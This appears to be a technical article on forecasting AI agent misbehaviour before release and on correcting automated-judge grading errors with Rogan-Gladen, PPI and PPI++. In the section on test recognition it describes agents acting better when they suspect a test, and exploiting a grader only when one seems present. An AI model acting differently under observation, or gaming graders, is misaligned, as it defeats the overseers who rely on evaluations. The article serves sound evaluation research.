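Replay is harder for an agent that uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. The developer can't safely give an unreleased agent access to live systems, because it might leak data or damage something during the test.

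OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools. It took about 120,000 coding sessions between its employees and GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The simulating model could see the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool calls and their results, and look up information through read-only connections.

To test the realism, the team showed a model based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending to each session and asked which was real. Simulated endings passed as real 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% that guessing would produce. This shows that the endings looked plausible to one model, not that the tools would really have returned those results. More reassuringly, when the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were roughly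 the same as in real use. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 showed more misbehaviour in most categories, but the paper does not compare them with GPT-5.5's actual use.

#### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Across three models, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using WildChat, the team also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

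WildChat is less useful for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected to agentic work, such as lying about tools. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six. The two figures are probably different kinds of average, and a few extreme errors may explain the larger one.

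### When a model recognises a test

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose it breaks the refund policy in 2% of cases when it thinks it is being tested and in 6% otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test tasks as tests and wrongly takes 5% of real requests to be tests, the measured rate will be about 2%, while the rate in production will be 5.8%. A larger test of the same kind would reduce random error but not this bias. The bias can also make an agent look worse than it is in production, for example if it tries to exploit the grader only when it thinks there is one.

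OpenAI's team measured how recognisable its tests were by asking GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, including all those from SWE-bench. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called `solution.py`.

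A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also examined the model's reasoning. In 29% of SWE-bench attempts, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how somebody would check or score its work. It did so in 62% to 76% of attempts at tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, but in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones.

Replay may even make the model slightly less suspicious that it is being tested than real use does. A reply under a forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models start to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens less often in a simulation without realistic tools.

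### What replay misses

A replayed conversation stops after the new model's reply, so it doesn't show what the user would have said next. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating more turns. But if a refund agent asks a confusing question, the damage may not appear until the customer misunderstands it. The earlier turns also contain the old model's replies, and a new agent that would have handled the first message differently might never have reached that point.

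Past requests also can't include uses that people discover only after release. If a new version can read photographs of damaged goods, the old conversations will contain few or no photographs. Some behaviours are too rare for replay to measure, and OpenAI puts the limit for its method at about one in 200,000 messages.

Even without a new model, rates can change from week to week. For a typical behaviour, the team found that rates varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions may have caused some of the variation. The team had used conversations from a long period to cover more situations, but now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

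### Shadow runs and staged release

A company can test the new agent on requests as they arrive instead of relying on old data. In a shadow run, the current agent serves the customer while the new one works on a copy of the request. In a staged release, the new agent serves a small share of customers, and the company increases the share if the results are good.

| | Replay | Shadow run | Staged release |
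|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Past | Current | Current |
| Customers see the new agent's replies | No | No | Yes |
| Actions take effect | No | No | Yes |
| Customers can suffer from failures | No | No | Yes |

A shadow run has the same difficulty with tools as replay. The new agent can look up a customer's order, but the company has to block or simulate any refund. If the agent asks the customer a question, nobody will answer. Shadow runs are therefore most informative for tasks that the agent can finish from the original request.

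A shadow run has the advantage that both agents attempt the same requests. Suppose the current agent succeeds at 72.5% of requests and the new one at 77.5%. On 10% of requests only the new agent succeeds, and on 5% only the current one does. With 500 requests, a shadow run would estimate the improvement as 5 points, give or take 3.4. If the company instead gave each agent 500 different requests in a staged release, the margin of error would be 5.4 points, so it couldn't be confident that the new agent was better at all. To match the shadow run's precision, it would need about 1,270 requests per agent.

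Only a staged release gives direct evidence of how customers react and whether the agent's actions work in the real systems. It also uses the production software, and differences between that software and the simulation probably caused many of OpenAI's largest errors. The company should choose the customers at random, because employees and volunteers may bring different tasks or be more skilled at using the agent. It should also compare the new agent with the current one over the same period, so that a change in the mix of requests isn't mistaken for a change in quality.

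A small trial is weak evidence of how a system will perform under full load. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a way to test this before release by replaying recorded agent sessions on the servers. Throughput was only about 60% of what public recordings had suggested when the sessions came from the model about to be released. The test also showed that the system distributed requests unevenly.

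Shadow runs and staged releases both depend on deciding which attempts succeeded. If the company uses a judge for this, the comparison can be wrong even with thousands of requests. Suppose both refund agents really succeed 72.5% of the time, but the new one writes more confident closing messages. If the judge accepts 40% of the new agent's failures and only 20% of the current agent's, the new agent will appear 5.5 points better.

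## How can the errors of an automated grader be corrected?

A company can have experts check a random sample of its judge's verdicts, measure how often the judge is wrong, and adjust the reported success rate. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which of the unchecked verdicts are mistakes. The methods below assume that the judge stays the same.

### Solving for the true success rate

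The judge's acceptance rate q depends on the true success rate p through the equation q = FPR + J × p. If the company knows FPR and J, it can solve for p:

p = (q − FPR) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. At release, the refund company's judge accepts 74.4% of attempts, with an FPR of 0.20 and a J of 0.75. The corrected success rate is (0.744 − 0.20)/0.75 = 72.5%, which matches the true rate.

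In practice, the company has to estimate TPR and FPR from attempts that have both a verdict and a reference label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the resulting uncertainty in the variance of the estimate:

Var(p̂) ≈ [q(1−q)/n + (1−p)² × FPR(1−FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1−TPR)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of attempts that only the judge has graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of reference-labeled successes and failures. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly.

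Suppose the judge grades 5,000 requests, and experts check another 300 chosen at random, of which about 218 succeeded and 82 failed. If the company treated its estimates of TPR and FPR as exact, it would report a 95% margin of error of ±1.6 points. The full formula, which includes the uncertainty in those estimates, gives ±4.5. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of requests, the margin would only fall to ±4.2.

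Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between successes and failures. For this judge, the best split of 300 labels is about 178 successes and 122 failures, but that would reduce the margin only to ±4.4. The company also can't set this split in advance, because it doesn't know which cases are failures until the experts have identified them.

Dividing by J² matters much more. It multiplies the variance by 1.8 when J is 0.75 and by 25 when J is 0.2. The correction can also give an impossible answer. If the refund judge happened to accept 96% of a batch, the corrected success rate would be 101%.

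### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of TPR and FPR. It starts from the judge's acceptance rate and subtracts the judge's average error on an audit sample:

p̂ = q̂ − (1/m) × Σⱼ (judge's verdict − reference label)

The sum runs over the m audited attempts. Verdicts and reference labels are 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a wrong acceptance counts as +1, a wrong rejection as −1 and a correct verdict as 0. The method works because the average verdict minus the average error equals the average reference label, whatever the pattern of errors.

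In the refund example, the judge wrongly accepts 5.5% of all attempts and wrongly rejects 3.6%, so it overstates the success rate by 1.9 percentage points. If the audit sample shows the same error rates, subtracting 1.9 points from the judge's 74.4% gives a corrected estimate of 72.5%. With 5,000 judged and 300 audited requests, the margin of error is ±3.6 points. The 300 reference labels alone would give ±5.1 points.

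The judge improves the estimate because its errors vary less than the agent's results. The agent fails on 27.5% of requests, so the success rate in a sample of 300 depends heavily on which requests it includes. But the judge's verdict matches the label on 91% of requests, so 300 requests are enough to measure the average difference between verdict and label fairly precisely.

### How much weight to give the judge

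If the judge is poor, subtracting its average error can give a less precise estimate than ignoring it. A tuned version of the method, called PPI++, therefore adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

p̂ = ȳ + λ × (q̂ − q̂ₐ)

Here ȳ is the share of the audit sample that the experts accept, q̂ₐ is the share of it that the judge accepts, and q̂ is the judge's acceptance rate on the other requests. If the judge accepts more of the other requests than of the audit sample, the sample was probably harder than average, so the estimate should be higher than ȳ. The weight λ determines how much higher. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

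With λ = 0, the formula uses only the experts' labels, and with λ = 1, it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. With λ = 1/J, it is the Rogan-Gladen correction, provided that FPR and J come from the audit sample. In that case, q̂ₐ = FPR + J × ȳ, so ȳ + (q̂ − q̂ₐ)/J simplifies to (q̂ − FPR)/J.

The most precise estimate comes from

λ = n/(n + m) × J × p(1−p) / [q(1−q)]

For the refund judge, the weight is 0.74. An attempt that the judge accepts has a 92.6% chance of having really succeeded, compared with 14.1% for one it rejects. The weight is lower than it would be for a perfect judge because this gap is 78 points instead of 100, and the formula lowers it slightly further because n is limited.

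The table compares the refund judge with a much worse one, which has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.60. Their acceptance rates are almost the same, 74.4% and 74.5%, so the company couldn't tell them apart without an audit.

| Method | Weight λ, refund judge | Margin, refund judge (J = 0.75) | Weight λ, poor judge | Margin, poor judge (J = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 labels alone | 0 | ±5.1 | 0 | ±5.1 |
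| PPI++ | 0.74 | ±3.4 | 0.20 | ±5.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | ±3.6 | 1 | ±6.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.33 | ±4.5 | 5 | ±24.9 |

PPI++ gives the poor judge's verdicts little weight and relies mostly on the experts' labels, while Rogan-Gladen multiplies the noise in those verdicts by five. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that ordinary prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that no standard estimator using the same verdicts and labels is more precise than PPI++.

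In small samples, PPI++ can be worse than using the labels alone, because the company has to estimate λ from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels is at least 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.06 with 300 labels but 0.24 with 20. Verdicts of 0 or 1 are not normally distributed, so the rule is only a rough guide for them.

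### The limit on label savings

Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = p(1−p)/m × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)]

The first factor is the variance from the reference labels alone. The second factor can't fall below 1 − ρ², however many requests the judge grades, so m labels combined with the judge's verdicts are at most as informative as m/(1 − ρ²) labels alone. For the refund judge, ρ is 0.77 and the maximum gain is a factor of 2.4, so 300 labels can be at most as informative as about 730. With 5,000 judged requests, the 300 labels are as informative as about 670.

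*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for planning such an audit. To get a margin of ±3 points with 5,000 judged requests, the refund company would need about 390 labels instead of 850.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the gain can't exceed a factor of two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Suppose the judge is wrong as often as the agent fails, and the agent's success rate, p, is at least one half. The judge is then most useful when all of its errors are rejections of successful attempts. In that case the gain is at most 2p, which is below two for any agent that sometimes fails. The refund judge exceeds a factor of two because it is right on 91% of attempts, while the agent succeeds on 72.5%.

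This advantage shrinks as the agent improves. If the agent's success rate rose to 97% while the judge kept the same TPR and FPR, the limit would drop from 2.4 to 1.3, because most of the judge's rejections would be mistakes. Experts would have to provide most of the evidence about the best agents, even with a judge that is right about 95% of the time.

An automated judge can sometimes be more useful if a company records the judge's estimated probability of success instead of only its yes or no. Otherwise, estimates of 55% and 99% would both be recorded as the same verdict. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a model's full probabilities can affect how efficiently human labels correct it.

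### How the corrections performed

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan-Gladen correction in simulations of a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3. The judge graded 1,000 answers, and another 200 had reference labels. They tried 21 true success rates from 0 to 100% and repeated each test 10,000 times. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals from the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few success rates where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out.

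They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and the team used a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. For six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

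When labels are limited, the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than the labels alone only if ρ² exceeds one half. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough for the correction to help, though the best, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether correcting the same judge's errors saves or wastes labels may depend on the tasks.

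Chen and colleagues compared the methods on simulated judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When judges were right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

The real data consisted of 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. With 10% of the votes as reference labels, PPI++ and two equivalent methods gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

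PPI++ was clearly the best of these corrections, but the judges may not have helped at all. Chen and colleagues did not compare the corrections with an estimate from the human votes alone. With 41 to 49 votes, a simple 90% interval from those votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the published PPI++ intervals. In half of the combinations of judge and model pair, J was only 0.14. Under the rule from Mani and colleagues, PPI++ stops being useful at about that correlation when there are so few labels.

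A company should therefore measure J before relying on any correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J with a confidence interval, along with the judge's error rates and the audit's design. In the paper's tests on exam questions, one judge had an estimated J of 0.09 with an interval that included zero, so it may have been no better than guessing. The Rogan-Gladen interval for the model it graded covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

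### What has to stay the same

The efficiency results assume that the audit sample comes from the same population as the requests that only the judge has graded. Rogan-Gladen's advantage is that it can still work when this isn't true.

Suppose the share of easy refund requests falls to 35%, as in the earlier example, but the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. True success falls to 65.8% and the judge's acceptance rate to 69.3%. The company has no new reference labels, so it uses the audit sample from release.

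| Method | Estimate with the old audit sample | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels alone | 72.5% | +6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 68.8% | +3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 67.4% | +1.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 65.8% | 0 |

Prediction-powered inference still subtracts an average error of 1.9 points, although the error has risen to 3.6. The error rose because there are now more failures for the judge to accept by mistake, even though the judge has not become less accurate on either successes or failures. PPI++ does worse because its lower λ gives more weight to the old labels. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference was also biased when the success rate differed between the calibration and test data, but Rogan-Gladen was not.

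The Rogan-Gladen correction works only if TPR and FPR stay constant, and they can change even if the judge doesn't. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B judge answers by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, and estimated a J of 0.64 for mathematics and 0.18 for biology. If a company's work shifted from one subject to the other, the overall TPR or FPR would change. The company can reduce this problem by estimating the rates and correcting the results separately for each type of task, then combining them, but each type needs its own reference labels. Lee and colleagues suggest this for long and short responses, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version for groups in which a judge's performance varies.

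Prediction-powered inference does not need to assume constant error rates when it uses a fresh random audit sample. The judge can be accurate on one kind of request and very inaccurate on another, because the sample contains both in the right proportions. The sample must be random, or the company must know each request's chance of selection and weight the request accordingly. A sample of customer complaints would not work, because people who receive a refund by mistake seldom complain.

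If the company can audit regularly, PPI++ is normally the best choice. Rogan-Gladen is more useful when the labels are old, the judge's J is high and there is good reason to think its error rates have not changed.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Both corrections estimate how often the experts would accept the agent's work. If the experts make mistakes, this rate can differ from how often the work is correct. A larger audit makes the estimate of the acceptance rate more precise but does not correct for the experts' mistakes.

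Suppose the refund company's reviewers reject 5% of successes and accept 5% of failures. Although 72.5% of attempts succeed, the reviewers will accept 0.725 × 95% + 0.275 × 5%, or about 70.3%. With a current audit sample, prediction-powered inference and the Rogan-Gladen estimator will both converge on 70.3%.

Reviewer errors also make the Rogan-Gladen correction inaccurate when the success rate changes, which it could otherwise handle. About 12% of the attempts that these reviewers reject are really successes. If the reviewers and the judge make mistakes independently, the judge will accept most of these wrongly rejected attempts, so its measured false positive rate will be 0.29 instead of 0.20. If the true success rate later falls to 65.8%, correcting with the old measured rates will give 62.4%.

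Errors are harder to find when the judge and the reviewers both make them. If both wrongly conclude that a refund was within policy, the verdict matches the label and the audit counts it as correct. This risk is greater when another model provides the reference labels, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent test suite in which human experts scored only 15 of 54 cases and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. Human reviewers may also copy the judge's verdict if they see it first, so the company should hide it from them.

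Several people often label each case and take a majority vote, but this fails if they find the same cases hard. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) simulated 50,000 items, of which two reviewers labelled about 10%. When the reviewers' majority labels were used to correct an automated classifier, the 95% intervals for the overall rate contained the true value only 82% of the time in the easy scenario, 57% in the realistic one and 43% in the hard one. The average bias was below one point, but individual estimates varied up to about three times as much as the intervals implied, probably because each simulated pair of reviewers was too strict or too lenient in its own way. A real company has only one group of reviewers, so it can't average out these errors across groups.

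Some disagreements over grades reflect differences in judgment rather than errors, such as whether an agent should have offered an angry customer a goodwill payment. The company then has to decide whose verdict counts before it can say what the success rate means. Lee and colleagues assume that there is no disagreement or that a fixed procedure resolves it. They suggest that where people systematically disagree, the evaluation may have to estimate the distribution of their judgments.

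Chew and Williams propose a second correction, for the reviewers' own errors. A senior adjudicator rechecks a random part of the audit sample, and the company uses the adjudicator's decisions to correct the reviewers', just as it uses the reviewers' decisions to correct the judge's. In its simplest form, the estimate is the judge's acceptance rate, minus the judge's average error relative to the reviewers, minus the reviewers' average error relative to the adjudicator.

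In the refund example, if an adjudicator rechecks 75 of the 300 audited requests, the estimate is again centred on 72.5%, with a margin of ±5.7 points. Using only the judge and the 75 adjudicated cases, without the other reviews, would widen the margin to ±6.9 points. If the reviewers never made mistakes, the margin would be ±3.6 points without any adjudication. In Chew and Williams's simulations, intervals from the two-step method contained the true overall rate about 94% to 95% of the time. The extra reviews made the estimates more precise except in the hard scenario, where the reviewers' labels were weak predictors of the adjudicator's decisions.

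Many organisations already have senior staff settle disagreements between reviewers, but these staff often see only the disputed cases, so they miss cases where both reviewers made the same mistake. Chew and Williams recommend adjudicating disagreements more often but also including a random share of the cases on which all reviewers agreed.

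## What happens to the correction when the agent or the grader changes?

A correction for a judge's mistakes goes out of date when the judge's error rates change. Some months after release, the refund company's judge accepts 76.2% of attempts, and its false-acceptance rate has risen from 0.20 to 0.40. If the company still corrects with the rates it measured at release, it estimates a success rate of (0.762 − 0.20)/0.75 = 74.9%. The true rate is 65.8%, so the correction removes only 1.3 points of the raw figure's 10.4-point error. The agent succeeded 72.5% of the time at release, so the company will believe that the agent has improved when it has become worse.

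The other methods do little better with the old audit sample. Prediction-powered inference gives 74.3% and PPI++ gives 73.8%. Only fresh error rates give the correct estimate, (0.762 − 0.40)/0.55 = 65.8%. The work needed to measure them depends on what has changed.

| What changed | Do the old reference labels still hold? | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Yes | Run the new judge on attempts that experts have already labelled |
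| The standard for success | Not for the cases it affects | Have experts relabel those cases |
| The agent | Yes, but they describe the old agent's work | Have experts label a sample of the new agent's attempts |

### A different judge

Switching judges can make the corrected figure worse even if the new judge is better. Suppose the refund company had switched at release to a stricter judge with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.05, which raises J from 0.75 to 0.80. The new judge accepts 63.0% of attempts, and correcting that figure with the old judge's error rates gives 57.3%, although customers get the same service as before.

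A change of judge is the easiest change to correct for. Fiedler points out that a company that has kept its labelled attempts needs no new human labels, because it can run the new judge on those attempts and measure the new error rates. Before comparing a new agent with the old one, the company should also have the new judge grade the old agent's attempts. Otherwise, a stricter judge will make the new agent look worse than it is. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicts that when the judge model changes, scores for single answers will fluctuate more than choices between two answers. That is plausible, since a judge that grades every answer strictly can still pick the better of two.

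Companies don't always know that their judge has changed, because a provider can update a hosted model without notice. Verdicts also vary by chance, even when the judge is the same. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges grade the same 100 patches twice, and each judge repeated between 86 and 91 of its verdicts. Li could not tell how many of the changed verdicts came from chance and how many from changes at the provider. If verdicts vary only by chance, the correction still works as long as the judge's average error rates stay the same.

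### A different standard

People's standards can change while they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automated graders. The tool suggested criteria, had users mark some outputs as good or bad, and selected the graders that best matched those marks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs.

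The study was qualitative, with nine people working on an assigned task, so it shows that standards change but not how fast over months of production. If reviewers label the old agent's work in March and the new agent's in June, a change in their standards will look like a change in the agent. The company can avoid this by having reviewers label attempts from both agents together, in random order, without knowing which agent made each one.

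A company can also change the standard deliberately, as when the retailer shortens its return period from 60 days to 30. Suppose 8% of all attempts at release are correct refunds between day 31 and day 60, and the agent keeps paying them under the new policy. True success falls from 72.5% to 64.5%. If the judge's instructions still contain the old policy, it still accepts 74.4% of attempts, and the old correction still gives 72.5%. But the judge's FPR has risen from 0.20 to 0.37, because it still accepts most of these late refunds. To fix the correction, experts only have to relabel refunds in that 30-day window.

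Executable graders go out of date in the same way. A test that still requires refunds on day 45 will fail an agent that correctly refuses them, which lowers the TPR. Developers often test agents against a mock service, a simple imitation of a real one. If the payment provider starts requiring a currency code and the mock does not, an agent that leaves out the code will pass the test and fail in production, which raises the FPR. The test gives the same result on every run, so repeating it won't reveal the problem. The company has to check a sample of attempts against the provider's current system.

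### The same grader and a different agent

An unchanged grader can make different mistakes on a new agent's work. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of OpenAI's models, partly by the share of coding answers that would run without editing. A change in how the model formatted its code affected the result. A grader that runs the whole answer as code will reject a working program that has formatting marks around it. That is a mistake if a person will copy the program out of the answer, but not if a product will pass the whole answer to a computer, because the product would break.

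Li derives a formula for the effect on a comparison between two versions of an agent. Let 1 stand for the old version and 2 for the new one. If the judge treated both alike, it would accept a share FPR₁ + J₁p₂ of the new version's attempts. Any difference between this and the share that it really accepts is

δ = (TPR₂ − TPR₁) × p₂ + (FPR₂ − FPR₁) × (1 − p₂)

So q₂ = FPR₁ + J₁p₂ + δ, while q₁ = FPR₁ + J₁p₁. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change that the judge reports:

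q₂ − q₁ = J₁ × (p₂ − p₁) + δ

The measured change equals the true change, p₂ − p₁, multiplied by the shrinkage factor J₁, plus δ, which statisticians call differential error. The error in the comparison is therefore δ − (1 − J₁)(p₂ − p₁). When the two versions are almost equally good, the second term is close to zero, so nearly all of the error is δ.

Correcting the new version's acceptance rate with the old error rates gives

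(q₂ − FPR₁)/J₁ = p₂ + δ/J₁

The correction undoes the shrinking, but it also enlarges δ by dividing it by J₁. The same algebra applies to one agent at two dates. In the refund example, the FPR rises by 0.20 and 34.25% of attempts fail, so δ is 0.20 × 34.25 = 6.85 points. Dividing by J₁ = 0.75 gives 9.1 points, the gap between 74.9% and 65.8%.

A weak judge makes this much worse. Suppose a new version is really 4 points better, J₁ is 0.3 and δ is 5 points. The raw verdicts show an improvement of 0.3 × 4 + 5 = 6.2 points. This is only 2.2 points too high, because shrinking the real improvement from 4 points to 1.2 offsets part of δ. Correcting the verdicts with the old error rates gives an improvement of 4 + 5/0.3, or about 20.7 points.

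#### Sharing one calibration between models

Fiedler shows that prediction-powered inference has the same problem if a company uses labels from one model's answers to correct the estimate for another model. In that case, the only weight that removes the bias is 1/J, the Rogan-Gladen weight.

Fiedler also tested shared calibration on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, comparing the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the results in percentage points, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. A positive number means Gemma 3 was more accurate.

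| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −11.5 | −3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration | −21.8 | −5.7 |
| PPI++ with separate calibration | +13.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, the raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and shared calibration nearly doubled the apparent gap. The 95% interval after shared calibration ran from −34 to −12 points, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's, with a J of 0.53 compared with 0.18. Separate calibration identified the right model as better but overstated the difference.

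Fiedler recommends comparing J between the models before sharing a calibration. This would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the two values of J, 0.64 and 0.67, did not differ significantly. Shared calibration in mathematics still gave an interval for the difference in accuracy that excluded zero, although the two models were almost equally accurate. If TPR and FPR both rise by 0.10, J does not change but δ is 10 points, so a company should compare the two rates separately. This requires labels for the new agent's work, and a company that has them can usually calibrate on them directly.

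#### When a judge reverses a ranking

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 of the other 20, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20. B is more accurate, by 95% to 85%. But on the 20 questions the judge got wrong, models lose credit for right answers and gain it for wrong ones, so A scores 95% and B scores 85%.

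The proof assumes that the better models get right every question that the judge gets right, which is seldom exactly true. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues ranked the ten best models on MMLU, an exam benchmark, using answers from Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right. The order changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

They also show that a high agreement rate gives little protection. A judge that agrees with the reference labels on 90% of every model's answers could overstate one model's success by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Only models more than 20 points apart would then be certain to rank in the right order. This is a worst case, and it doesn't establish how far real judges mislead a company deciding on an upgrade.

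### Twenty upgrades with unchanged judges

Li's main experiment addresses this question with 35 entries from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that share a harness called mini-SWE-agent. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the others changed the harness, the reasoning effort or the model variant. For each of 250 issues, three judges (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) read the issue and the patch and decided whether the patch resolved it, but they couldn't run the code. The reference label was the benchmark's test result. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable before it finished, so Li reports its results separately.

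The paper is a preprint with one author. Li wrote down the hypotheses and rules in advance, but in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify the dates. Neither the code nor the individual verdicts are public. GPT-6 Sol helped design the study, analyse the data and write the paper.

The judges recognised most good patches but were poor at spotting bad ones. For the median agent, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each accepted 66% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. These rates varied widely between agents, with GPT-6 Sol accepting 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's.

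Some of this variation could arise because agents fail on different issues, and some issues are harder to judge. Li therefore compared verdicts on patches for the same issue with the same test result, and all three judges still treated the agents differently. Li detected differential error in 32 of the 60 comparisons (20 pairs with three judges each), versus about 1% of comparisons in simulations of a judge that treated all agents alike.

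The change measured by a judge differed from the change measured by the tests by 3.8 points on average and 11.6 at most. These errors are large for decisions about upgrades, since half of the 20 pairs differed by less than five points on the tests. The errors also tended to favour the new version, by 2.8 points on average. In one case, a change of harness and settings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the test result by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini measured an improvement of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol one of 9.6.

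Bad decisions were less common than these errors might suggest. In 8 of 60 comparisons, the judge found a significant improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in 3 it missed an improvement that the tests had established. No judge confidently preferred a version that was significantly worse. The judges also ranked all 35 agents fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.79. A simulated judge that treated all agents alike would have disagreed with the tests in about 33% of comparisons instead of 18%, probably because it would have missed more of the real improvements. The bias towards newer versions makes a judge more likely to detect real improvements, but also more likely to report improvements that the tests haven't established.

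#### Reusing the old version's error rates

Li then corrected each new version's acceptance rate with error rates from the previous version. The average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the correction made the estimate less accurate in 59 of 60 comparisons. In 35% of them, the corrected rate fell below zero or above 100%.

Differential error explains only part of the increase. The judges' median J was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied every error, including the sampling error in the old rates, by roughly 3 to 5. When Li simulated judges that had the same error rates for every agent, reusing the old rates still made the average error 1.5 to 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.2 times in the observed data.

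The harm from reusing old error rates also depends on the judge. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 managed to grade, reuse raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. Reuse didn't help with any of the four judges.

#### Better agents, more convincing failures

The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from agents with higher success rates. On the same issues, this share was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the worse half. The judges also accepted more of the better agents' good patches, but that difference was smaller. They were therefore worse at telling the better agents' successes from their failures. If this holds in production, J will fall as a company's agent improves, even if nobody changes the judge.

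Faulty tests could produce the same pattern. If strong agents write correct patches that the tests wrongly reject, a judge that accepts them will seem mistaken. To check, Li had GPT-5.5 review 175 patches that failed the tests but were accepted by most of the judges, with the maintainers' fix for comparison. It disagreed with the tests on 41 of them (23%), and did so no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Adjusting for these disagreements lowered the judges' average false-acceptance rates by only two to four percentage points. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human has reviewed the patches yet.

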